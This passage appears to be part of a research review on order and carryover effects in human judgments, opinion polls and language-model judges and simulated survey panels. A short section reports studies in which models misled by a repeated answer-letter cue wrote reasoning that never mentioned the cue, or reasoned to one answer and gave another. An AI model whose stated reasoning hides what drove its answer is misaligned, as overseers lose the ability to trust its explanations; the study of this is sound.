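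Contrast is much harder to exclude. In a contrast effect, the current case looks worse because the previous one was strong, even though the judge had no expectation beforehand. In speed dating, people are more likely to turn someone down after meeting a very attractive person. If contrast were the cause, a stronger previous case should make a grant less likely even when the previous verdict was the same. In their slides, Chen and colleagues found no such pattern for judges or loan officers. But they estimated the strength of an asylum claim from the applicant's characteristics, which can miss what impressed the judge. They accept that contrast may play a part. The two explanations differ mainly in whether the judge forms the biased view before or after seeing the case, which a list of verdicts doesn't record.

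### When the last item pulls the next judgment towards it

Experiments on vision mostly find assimilation, a pull towards recent items that vision researchers call *serial dependence*. Fischer and Whitney published one of the studies that opened this field in 2014. In the usual design, a person looks at a blurred patch of stripes at a random angle, turns a bar on the screen to match it, and repeats this with many more patches. If the previous patch was a little clockwise of the current one, people tend to set the bar too far clockwise.

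*Serial dependence in visual perception* (Manassi, Murai and Whitney, 2023) combined results from more than 100 publications. Of the 22 that measured in degrees how an earlier patch shifted the judged angle of a later one, 19 found a shift toward the earlier patch. The median peak shift was about 2.2 degrees, a little over a third of the angle between adjacent minute marks on a clock. The effect faded over roughly 12 to 20 seconds, or three to five trials, and was weaker when the patches were far apart on the screen. It occurred only between similar items, so a nearly vertical patch had little effect on a nearly horizontal one.

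All ten publications on judging the number of dots also found attraction. Results for faces varied more. Judgments of a face's identity shifted strongly toward the previous face, while results for attractiveness ranged from clear attraction to repulsion.

Outside the laboratory this bias is often useful. *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* explains that objects rarely change from one moment to the next, so blending what we see now with what we just saw smooths out blinks, shadows and other disturbances. That assumption fails for medical images that arrive in random order, because one patient's scan gives no information about the next patient's. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether earlier images affect radiologists' judgments in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*. They put radiologists' average daily error rate at 3–5%.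 The 2023 meta-analysis lists this work among the studies showing that people's judgments of a shape shift towards shapes they saw earlier.

An ideal observer would rely more on the previous pattern when the current one is unclear, and less when the previous one was unclear. Gallagher and Benton (2022), in *Stimulus uncertainty predicts serial dependence in orientation judgements*, varied the noise in both patterns. As expected, noise in the current pattern affected how strongly judgements were pulled toward the previous one, but they found no good evidence that noise in the previous pattern did. The bias seems cruder than it would be if people weighed the evidence carefully.

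### What might decide the direction

Asylum judges swing away from their last decision, while people matching stripes drift towards the last item. Both effects are stronger when consecutive items are similar and close together in time, so these conditions can't by themselves explain the difference in direction. The clarity of the current item also matters in both cases. All three factors seem mainly to set the size of carryover, although a longer gap may sometimes reverse its direction. Manassi and colleagues cite one experiment in which judgments shifted away from patterns seen up to minutes earlier.

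Timing may explain part of the difference. An asylum hearing typically lasts several hours, so a visual bias that fades within 20 seconds is gone long before the next ruling. Baseball pitches come about 20 seconds apart, so the bias might just last until the next pitch. If it does, a stronger effect in the opposite direction outweighs it.

It also matters whether people had to make a decision about the earlier item. In *Laws of concatenated perception*, patterns that people only saw mostly pushed later judgments away, while earlier decisions pulled later judgments toward them. People's previous responses predicted their errors better than the previous patterns did. Can and Collins (2025), in *Repulsion from and attraction towards previous stimuli and responses*, report that the direction also depends on how people respond and how long they see the pattern. Having made a decision can't fully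 explain the direction, because judges and umpires decide every case and still swing away from their last decision.

The remaining difference is what people expect of the series. The loan officers knew that about two-thirds of the loans in the pool were good, so after several approvals a bad one could easily seem due. Someone matching stripes has no such expectation about how many patches will be clockwise. People who are unsure of the mix can also make the opposite error and expect a streak to continue. In an early draft of their paper, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) give the example of sports fans who don't know how well a player is shooting that day, so they take a few successful shots as evidence of good form and expect more. Their own data showed no strong sign of this, but experienced people in those settings knew roughly what mix to expect.

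This explanation is plausible, but these studies didn't test it, because none of them changed people's expectations while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could do this by giving two groups the same random series of loan files and telling only one group that half are good. If expectation decides the direction of carryover, only that group should swing away from its last decision. So far, studies have found human carryover in both directions, as have opinion polls.

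### Correcting scores after the event

Contest organisers often randomise the running order to make judging fairer. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) point out that this helps only on average, because someone still has to go first in any one contest. They note that in figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's final percentile by 2% on average.

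Their alternative is to correct the scores statistically. They assume that a judge can compare a performer only with those who have already appeared, so that the score of the performer in position *t* is

*y*ₜ = *x*(*t*, *r*ₜ) + random error

where *r*ₜ is the performer's rank among the first *t*, and *x* is the score that the judge typically gives for that rank at that point. Suppose a judge always gives the first skater a cautious 7, and later gives the tenth skater 9 for being second best so far. The raw scores put the tenth skater above the first even if the first was the best of all. The method instead treats the 9 as meaning "second of ten" and inserts that skater in second place. Repeating this for every skater builds up a complete ranking. In simulations and on ratings that Wang and Pananjady collected online, it often came closer to the true ranking than the raw scores did.

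The correction would not remove the swing that Chen and colleagues found. In this model, a score depends on how many earlier performers were better or worse, but not on which of them performed most recently. The formula therefore does not adjust for a judge who marks a skater down because the previous one did well.

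## The Clinton–Gore poll and its repetition with language models

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, take the results from David Moore's 2002 review of question-order effects.

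| Rated honest | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

The baseline for each man is his rating when his question came first, because those respondents had not yet heard the question about the other man. Clinton's rating was 7 points higher when his question came second, and Gore's was 8 points lower. Each rating moved towards the other, which is called assimilation. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone would often produce differences of about three points, so the shifts are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

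Moore's review also covers three polls in which order had other effects. The next table leaves out people who didn't give a usable answer to both questions, so its Clinton and Gore figures are higher than those above. In the 1996 poll on racial hostility, a "yes" means the respondent thought many or almost all members of one race disliked the other. The baseball question was whether Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, both banned over gambling scandals, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame.

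| Questions A and B | "Yes" to A, asked first → second | "Yes" to B, asked first → second | Answers differ, A first | Answers differ, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest, Gore honest | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| Gingrich honest, Dole honest | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| Whites dislike blacks, blacks dislike whites | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% | 17.9% | 19.8% |
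| Rose eligible, Jackson eligible | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% | 34.2% | 19.0% |

The gap between the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole widened from 21 points to 31, a contrast effect. When asked about second, both hostility ratings rose and both baseball players lost support.

Some pairs of questions show no such shift. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity, one concerning Germany and the other Europe. They found no evidence that order changed the answers, although people took longer over whichever question came first. A sample of that size could miss a shift of a few points, but an effect as large as the one on racial hostility would probably have shown up.

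### The same amount of disagreement in both orders

The ratings changed by several points with the order of the questions, but the share of people who trusted only one of the two men barely changed. It was 22.1% when Clinton came first and 22.5% when Gore came first (last two columns of the table).

Wang and Busemeyer call this the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question". For any two yes-or-no questions A and B, it states that

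P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)

The left side is the chance that the two answers disagree when A comes first, and the right side is the same chance when B comes first. The left side minus the right side is *q*, which should be zero. For Clinton and Gore, the two sides are 0.221 and 0.225, and *q* is −0.003 when calculated from the unrounded values.

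The ordinary rules of probability don't require *q* to be zero, because the two sides come from different groups of people. If people tried to be consistent only when Clinton came first, the left side would be smaller. The close match in this poll is also partly luck. With samples of this size, *q* has a standard error of about 0.028, so the poll could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points.

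In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) therefore tested the equality on 72 datasets. According to Inside Science, a science news service, these came from 66 Pew Research Center surveys, four Gallup surveys and two laboratory experiments. Each national survey had between 651 and 3,006 respondents. Overall, the equality held closely.

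The baseball poll is a clear exception, with a *q* of 0.15. Wang and Busemeyer argue that their theory should not hold for this poll, because the interviewer explained each player's offence just before asking about him, so the second answer could reflect both the first answer and the new information. This objection to the poll is reasonable, but it limits the equality to questions asked without an explanation.

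### Where the equality comes from

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics that physicists use for quantum measurements, in which measuring one property can disturb another. Their model doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. It represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles. The chance of a "yes" is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the "yes" axis. After the person answers, the arrow points along the axis of that answer.

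In the simplest illustration, 70% of people call Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 96% call Gore honest when asked about him first. The Clinton axes lie at 45 degrees to the Gore axes. Answering about Clinton, either way, leaves a person's arrow halfway between Gore's "yes" and "no", so that person has a 50% chance of calling Gore honest. The same happens in reverse, so both ratings are 50% in second place and the 26-point gap between them disappears.

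The angle between two axes is the same whichever one you start from, so the chance of switching from "yes" on one question to "no" on the other doesn't depend on which came first. In the illustration, the two answers differ half the time in either order. Wang and Busemeyer prove that this equality also holds for more complicated states of mind with many dimensions. The illustration reproduces the closing gap but not the whole poll, because Clinton's rating falls when he is asked about second, while in Gallup's poll it rose.

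The model also predicts that someone in the illustration who calls Clinton honest and then answers the Gore question has only a 50% chance of calling Clinton honest again when asked a second time. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, object that for many questions we expect people to repeat their first answer, whatever they answered in between. Standard quantum models can't produce both this stability and an order effect.

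Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, replied with an experiment on 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and reported that the results supported the quantum prediction. But a changed answer also has more ordinary explanations, such as that thinking about Gore first may change how a person sees Clinton.

### A simpler explanation: some people repeat their first answer

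Suppose that a share *r* of respondents answer the second question by repeating their first answer, and that everyone else says what they would have said if it had come first. Clinton's rating in second place is then a mixture of Gore's 68% and his own 50%:

68*r* + 50(1 − *r*) = 57

This gives *r* = 7/18, or 0.39. The same calculation for Gore gives 8/18, or 0.44, so a single copying rate of about 0.4 accounts for both shifts.

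Only people who don't copy can give two different answers. If *D* is the share of people whose own opinions of the two men differ, the chance of disagreement is

(1 − *r*) × *D*

Neither *r* nor *D* depends on which question came first, so this simple model satisfies the equality exactly. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) proves this for the case where opinions of the two men are independent, meaning that knowing someone's view of Clinton doesn't help predict their view of Gore.

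Independence is a poor assumption here, though. If the answers were independent, *D* would be 0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68, or 0.50, and with *r* at 0.42 the model would predict disagreement of 0.29. The actual figure was 0.22, which excludes people without a usable pair of answers. Excluding them from the prediction too makes the fit worse, because *r* then averages 0.33 and the prediction rises to 0.32.

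The obvious fix is to allow the two opinions to be correlated, since people who trusted Clinton were more likely to trust Gore. If about a third of people privately rated the two men differently, a copying rate of 0.33 would produce the right amount of disagreement. This correlation is not carryover, because it would exist even if Gallup had asked the two questions a month apart.

But copying can't be the general explanation for people's answers. It always pulls two ratings together, so it can't widen the gap between Gingrich and Dole or raise both hostility ratings. It also predicts larger shifts for pairs with a larger gap. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues checked this prediction across their datasets and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.04). *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds to Wang and colleagues with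 a wider class of models that use only ordinary probability and in which people repeat earlier choices.

A poll that satisfies the equality therefore doesn't reveal how people arrived at their answers. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* still treats the equality as a signature of quantum-like thinking, but copying has the same signature. Small departures from it are also hard to detect. Suppose people repeat a "yes" half the time and a "no" only 30% of the time. With first-place ratings of 50% and 68%, Kang's formula gives

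*q* = (0.3 − 0.5) × (0.50 − 0.68) = 0.036

That is only slightly more than the standard error of the Clinton–Gore poll, so a poll of that size would usually miss it.

### Asking a language model about Clinton and Gore

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents because models answer quickly and cheaply. Kang tested whether one small open model, Qwen3-4B, satisfies the equality, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, including the Clinton–Gore pair. Three more were survey questions with the names changed, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the originals. Kang wrote the other five, including one about whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

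The model had to answer with a single label, and Kang read the probabilities of the two permitted labels directly instead of collecting many answers. For Clinton and Gore, the procedure began by asking about Clinton and recording the chance of "yes" and of "no". Kang then wrote "yes" into the history as the model's reply, asked about Gore and recorded the probabilities again. A separate copy of the conversation had "no" in the history instead. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the chance of each pair of answers:

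P(yes to Clinton, then no to Gore) = P(yes to Clinton) × P(no to Gore | "yes" to Clinton in the history)

Kang repeated all this with Gore first.

For survey questions, the labels were the letters A and B. In one version A meant "yes" and B meant "no", and in the other Kang swapped them. The choice of letters should make no difference, but for Clinton and Gore *q*, which can range from −1 to 1, was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other. For Gallup's respondents it was −0.003. Of the 13 pairs that used letters, four passed the test with one labelling and failed it with the other.

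Averaged over both labellings, five of the 18 pairs came within 0.02 of satisfying the equality. One of the five satisfied it despite a large order effect. In one order, the model had a 39% chance of answering "yes" to both questions and a 61% chance of answering "no" to both. In the other order, it always answered "no" to both. The two answers always matched, so *q* was zero, although the chance of a "yes" differed by 39 points between the orders. The 39% is itself an average of about 68% with one labelling and 9% with the other.

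### Why near-certain answers don't describe a population

Kang calls a pair *saturated* if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey. That was possible for eight pairs, and seven of them were saturated.

If 53% of Gallup's respondents call Clinton honest, the public is divided. A model that answers "yes" with a probability of 99.9% is more like one person with a fixed opinion. Asking it a thousand times produces about 999 identical answers, but doesn't measure how opinion varies among a thousand people.

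Near-certain answers also distort the order test. If the model is sure of every answer, its two answers either always agree or always disagree in a given order, so *q* can only be close to −1, 0 or 1. A slight change in wording can move *q* between these values. For one pair, telling the model to answer as an average American moved *q* from −0.01 to −1.00.

Averaging over the two labellings can then create the appearance of a divided public. If a model always picks the letter A, whatever it stands for, it will say "yes" every time with one labelling and "no" every time with the other. The average will be 50% "yes", but only because the model prefers a letter.

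The instruction to play an average American may have made the saturation worse. If 53% of the public would say "yes", then the typical person says "yes", and a model that gives that answer every time is following the instruction. Kang suggests using many different personas or models to produce variation between respondents, and notes that repeated sampling from a single model doesn't do this. The experiment covered only one small model, and larger ones may spread their probabilities more widely. Still, anyone who treats a model's probabilities as population percentages should check for saturation first.

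### A panel of invented Koreans

In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) gave language models about 8,000 invented profiles of Korean adults, each with an age, occupation, home province and short life story, and asked the models to answer as each person. They then compared the answers about digital habits with those in a large national survey.

Kim and Cho tested the effect of order by having Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a 36-item questionnaire as each of 1,144 of these personas. The model answered all 36 items in one reply, so any carryover happened within that reply, not between turns. Each persona completed the questionnaire three times in the same fixed order and once in its own random order. The repeated fixed-order runs show how much the answers vary by chance.

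| Uses | National survey | Fixed order | Random order | Answers changed between two fixed-order runs | Answers changed from fixed to random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 70% | 33% | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| Paid subscriptions | 23% | 40% | 50% | 11% | 15% |
| Generative AI | 14% | 41% | 47% | 5% | 11% |
| Social networks | 61% | 50% | 53% | 7% | 11% |
| YouTube | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

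The figures for short videos and YouTube cover only people who use online video services. For short videos, changing the order altered more than twice as many answers as running the questionnaire again in the same order. For paid subscriptions, most of the changed answers could be chance variation, but the overall rate still rose by 10 points, while two of the fixed-order runs differed by only one point. Counting changed answers can therefore make an order effect look smaller than it is. The overall rate shows a systematic shift more clearly because random changes in opposite directions cancel out.

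The average error across eight such habits fell from 16.8 percentage points in the fixed order to 14.8 in random order. The improvement came entirely from the question on short videos. For the other seven habits, the average error rose from 14.0 to 15.5 points, mainly because the panel overestimated the use of subscriptions and generative AI even more in random order than in the fixed order.

Kim and Cho suggest that questions about streaming services and YouTube may have distorted answers to the short-video question, which came straight after them. The wording also mattered. The question described short videos as a streaming service, and when a separate experiment instead named the places where people watch them, the share of personas who said they watched them rose from 32% to 77%. Random order spreads the influence of neighbouring questions more evenly, but it doesn't show how the model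 would have answered each question alone, which neither version of the questionnaire tested.

Using many personas didn't fully prevent saturation either. In every run, every persona that used online video services also claimed to use YouTube, while 7% of the real users of those services did not.

### Making use of the earlier answers

In some work with simulated respondents, the influence of one answer on the next is an advantage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, try to predict how a particular real person would answer new survey questions from their background and some earlier answers. The usual method puts each new question in a separate prompt. For the World Values Survey, that would take 25 million prompts and cost an estimated $11,000 at least with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

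Li and colleagues instead put related questions in the same prompt, so that the model can use its answer to one when answering the next. For example, someone's view of the importance of religion helps predict their view of same-sex marriage. Within each group, the method starts with the questions most similar to ones the person has already answered. These should be the easiest to predict, so the model should have more reliable answers to build on.

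In tests on four large surveys with four language models, this cut the number of tokens by more than half and made the work between 3.3 and 14 times faster. Accuracy generally improved as well. The earlier predictions may not be the only reason, because grouping the questions also gives the model more of the person's real answers when it predicts each new one.

Using earlier answers suits this task because people's opinions are correlated. But a model that relies on its first answer to predict the second may exaggerate the correlation, which is a problem for anyone trying to measure it. The model may also get someone's view of same-sex marriage wrong because it first wrongly predicted that religion matters little to them, even if it would have predicted that view correctly from their background alone.

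## Runs of the same answer: what they do to a model's next verdict

People often show a language model a few solved examples before giving it a new item. To sort film reviews, for instance, a user might supply four reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then ask about a fifth. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues measured how such labels affect GPT-3's next answer.

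"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) reports that GPT-3 overused labels that were common among the four examples in its prompt, and gave extra weight to the most recent one. After three positive reviews and then one negative, the smallest GPT-3 model in the study answered "negative" for nearly 90% of the test reviews, although half of them were positive. Changing only the order of four examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%. The model also copied answers when it completed facts, such as where a person was born. It repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, when that was correct only 24.7% of the time.

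Zhao and colleagues estimated the bias by replacing the new review with the text "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative. After one pair of examples, the model called "N/A" positive with a probability of 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by the one it received for "N/A" and rescales the results to add up to one. A real review with a 60% probability of "positive" then comes out as negative:

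0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 for "positive", and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05 for "negative"

This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It removes any lean towards a label, including one the model would have had without examples, so the 61.8% does not measure carryover alone.

Later work found the same bias in newer models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, repeated the four-example review test and found a weaker effect in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. In *BiasICL* (2025), the rate at which models diagnosed skin cancer or a collapsed lung from medical images rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B mark another model's answers about videos and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" in the examples it was given. The paper describes the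 resulting bias as directional rather than symmetric.

### When the right answer is always the same letter

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter, then asked a new question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models misled by this pattern still wrote detailed reasoning for their wrong answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

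This is similar to the ten spelling answers, except that each "yes" in the spelling test followed from the word being tested, whereas the position of the right option is unrelated to the question's content. If a careless examiner put every right answer first, choosing the first option would be a good strategy until a question broke the pattern.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including misleading examples. When a cue influenced an answer, models that reason at length before answering described it much more reliably than other models did. These descriptions make the bias easier to spot in a transcript but do not remove it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes replies in which the reasoning leads to the correct answer and the model then gives a different one.

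### The AMEL study

All these experiments gave the model labelled examples. In *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested whether a conversation full of earlier verdicts has a similar effect. The study used 84,088 responses from 12 models by five providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The models judged whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. For each question, Temkit wrote seven clearly good test items, seven borderline and seven clearly bad. A model judged each item ten times in new sessions, and ten times after each of several histories. Each history had 5, 10, 20 or 50 turns, and its verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit wrote these verdicts in advance, and each was correct for the item it followed.

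The study's *bias score* is

P(target answer | item, history) − P(target answer | item alone)

The target is "yes" for the mostly-yes histories and "no" for the other two. A positive score means the target answer became more common. The overall score was −0.054, which Temkit interprets as a shift of about five percentage points towards "no", with mostly-no histories having the strongest effect.

By the paper's own formula, the answers moved in the opposite direction. The score after a mostly-no history was −0.113, which means "no" became 11.3 percentage points less common.

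| History | Target answer | Bias score | Change in the share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | no | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Half and half | no | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | yes | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

The overall figure of −0.054 is the average of three scores that don't all count the same answer, so it has no simple meaning. Averaging the last column instead gives a rise of about nine points in "yes" answers.

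Other results in the paper agree with the printed formula, which suggests that the error is in the interpretation rather than in the formula. On the code items, Temkit recorded the probability that a reply would begin with "Yes". Without a history, this was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and the paper reports that it rose after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. On the same items, 50 balanced turns gave bias scores of −0.30 and −0.45. If those scores were moves towards "no", the probability of "no" would have risen from about 87% to 117% in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 86% to 131% in Llama 3.2 3B, which is impossible.

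An appendix also lists five borderline comments that GPT-4.1 Nano had judged inappropriate ten times out of ten in new sessions. After ten turns with mostly "no" answers, it called all five appropriate every time. These are extreme cases of the general result. Temkit notes that the answers moved away from the history, but treats them as extreme cases of resistance to it. Temkit has released the responses, so anyone can check this by counting the "yes" answers in each condition.

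### What AMEL says about assimilation

On average, "yes" was six points less common after a mostly-yes history than after a mostly-no history of the same length, the opposite of what assimilation would produce. The gap seems to be larger for borderline items, where the coefficients of a statistical model in another appendix imply that "yes" rose by about 21 points after mostly-no histories, 16 after balanced ones and 4 after mostly-yes ones. The averages point to contrast, although the paper doesn't test this difference directly and individual models may behave differently.

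Contrast explains why results differed between the three histories, but not why "yes" became more common after all of them. The models may have been too strict without a history. A third of the code items were clearly good, yet GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of starting with "Yes" averaged only 13% across the set. The correctly judged examples in the histories could have shown it what counts as production-ready. The scores for clearly bad items hardly changed, which fits this explanation, so some of the changed verdicts may have been improvements.

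In a further test, 50 factual exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, replaced the 50 balanced verdicts. The results below show how much the share of "yes" rose on the code items compared with a new session.

| History of 50 turns | GPT-4.1 Nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced verdicts | 30 points | 45 points |
| Factual questions and answers | 5 points | 18 points |

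Earlier judgments clearly affected the model's next verdict more than unrelated conversation did. But the factual exchanges were probably shorter than the code reviews, so the length of the history, rather than its content, may explain part of the difference.

Temkit also tested whether the position of a run matters, by placing five mostly-no turns at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end or spread through it. The other 45 turns were balanced. The bias scores were almost the same, at −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that five mostly-no turns anywhere are enough to cause the bias. But 50 balanced turns gave an average of about −0.375 for the same two models and items. The five mostly-no turns therefore made no visible difference, so the test can't show whether their position matters.

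The number of turns also made little difference to the average score, which was about the same with five turns as with fifty. In a separate test, however, Llama's probability of "Yes" kept rising from five turns to fifty.

### Changed verdicts and sorted items

The effect was larger on items where the model was unsure, just as it was larger for umpires on close pitches. The average score was −0.041 for items that got the same answer in every new session and −0.135 for the least certain items.

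For each combination of model, item and history, Temkit also compared the most common of the ten answers with the most common answer in new sessions. The two answers differed in 15.3% of combinations overall, and in 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Temkit suggests that someone judging 10,000 items should therefore expect history to change about 1,500 verdicts.

Some of these changes will have happened by chance, but the study would have needed a second set of baseline answers to show how many. New sessions gave mixed answers in about 12% of the cells for which the paper reports this. If half of those cells changed by chance, which is a rough upper limit, they would account for about six of the 15 percentage points. The session history therefore probably caused most of the changes, but 15.3% is too high an estimate of its effect.

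Unusable answers add more uncertainty. The program that read the replies could not find a clear "yes" or "no" in 7% of them, mostly because two models gave long conditional answers. Temkit calculated that the overall effect could almost disappear if all the unusable answers had gone against it, though that is unlikely.

In another experiment, three models judged all 21 items of each kind in one session, so each model's history consisted of its own earlier verdicts. The clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the time the bad items began. Temkit describes this as dramatic drift, in which a model's own answers create an increasingly biased context.

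A model with no carryover would produce the same rise, because the right answers change from "yes" to "no" along the list, as the paper acknowledges in an appendix. Overall, the sorted sessions also gave nearly the same answers as new sessions, with a score of −0.015. The answers differed more from those in new sessions when good and bad items alternated, with a score of −0.116.

Temkit's main advice is to judge each item in a new session when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, and this holds whichever way earlier answers bias the verdict. Mixing good and bad items is also sensible because it keeps an item's quality from being confused with its position, but these results don't show that it reduces carryover. The advice to "brace for a residual negativity drift" could do harm, because correcting for a drift towards "no" would make an existing excess of "yes" worse.

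### Good items make the next one look worse

Earlier work on search engines had found contrast in language models. Companies and researchers use human assessors, and increasingly language models, to score how well a document answers a search query. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the first documents in a batch affect the scores of later ones. Researchers call this effect *threshold priming* because they think the early documents set the standard for the rest.

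Each batch ended with four or eight documents that human assessors had scored 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. These followed either highly relevant documents (score 3) or irrelevant ones (score 0), and the model scored the whole batch in a single reply. The final documents and the batch length were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain a difference in the final documents' scores.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B all gave the same documents lower scores after highly relevant documents than after less relevant ones. GPT-4 did this on nine of the ten search topics when each part of the batch had four documents. Llama 2 70B was less consistent. It showed the same effect in the shortest batches, no clear effect in longer ones, and a slight opposite effect when both parts had eight documents. The experiment didn't also score the documents on their own, so we can't tell whether good documents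 lowered the later scores, poor ones raised them, or both.

These models are several generations old, but *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) found a related pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model read 30 research proposals in one prompt and accepted or rejected them in order. The researchers repeated this with 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 66.6% of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73.0% of those that followed a rejection.

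As with the loan officers' fixed mix of files, part of this gap could arise without carryover, because the proposals left after a strong one are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, that can explain a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 points, which is about half of the 6.4 points observed. Li and Ding then fitted a model that allows for the quality of each proposal and for differences in strictness between batches. Leaving out an adjustment for the first proposal, the simplest version is

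log-odds of acceptance = proposal quality + batch strictness + *β* × previous verdict

The *log-odds* is the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. The previous verdict counts as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so a negative *β* means that the model is less likely to accept after an acceptance than after a rejection. *β* was negative for all three models. For Gemini it was −0.53, which would lower an even chance of acceptance to 37%. For Claude it was −1.06, which would lower an even chance to 26%, and Claude's answers also depended on the two verdicts before the last one.

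Being first on the list also raised a proposal's chance of acceptance by Claude. In a simulation based on Claude's results, with six equally good proposals, the first had a 91% chance of acceptance and the second had a 42% chance. For Gemini, the chance was about the same in every position.

As with the asylum judges, the verdicts alone can't show why the models shifted. In both experiments, the model could read every item before judging the first, which is impossible in an ordinary session.

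Attempts to remove threshold priming have had mixed results. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) instructed models to take on different personalities. A highly agreeable personality reduced the gap between the two kinds of batch in all eight test set-ups for two Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5. They did not check accuracy, and a smaller gap does not guarantee it, since an assessor that gave every document a 2 would have no gap.

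### Separating the verdict from the case

Labels on examples make a model more likely to give the same answer, while strong items seem to make its later verdicts less favourable. In most sessions the two effects occur together, because a strong item usually gets a "yes". Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*.

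The researchers gave models a company's written policy, three past cases and a new request, such as a refund for a computer game. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. The past cases were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed so that the policy clearly favoured either approval or denial. The researchers could attach either decision to either kind of case, or leave the decision out. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

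| Decision shown with the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 42 points on average. When no decisions were shown, approvals were 26 points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects (33 and 21 points). Claude Haiku 5.5, tested only on the recorded decisions and with invented policies, shifted by 31 points. The influence of labels that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 is therefore still strong in models from 2026, at least for close decisions. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it.

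The push from the facts lowered approvals even where approval was right. Human annotators judged 39 of the requests to be clearly approvable or clearly deniable under the policy, and the push was about equally strong in both groups (25 and 23 points). The push might still be sensible in some cases, since a customer who played a game for three hours looks less deserving after three customers who played for less than two hours got refunds.

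The balance between the two effects depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, rather than the new one, the pull of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9, while the push from the facts stayed at 22. By a rough calculation from the published averages, compared with correctly denied cases, correctly approved near-copies of the new request raised approvals by about 17 points, but correctly approved near-copies of a different request lowered them by about 7.

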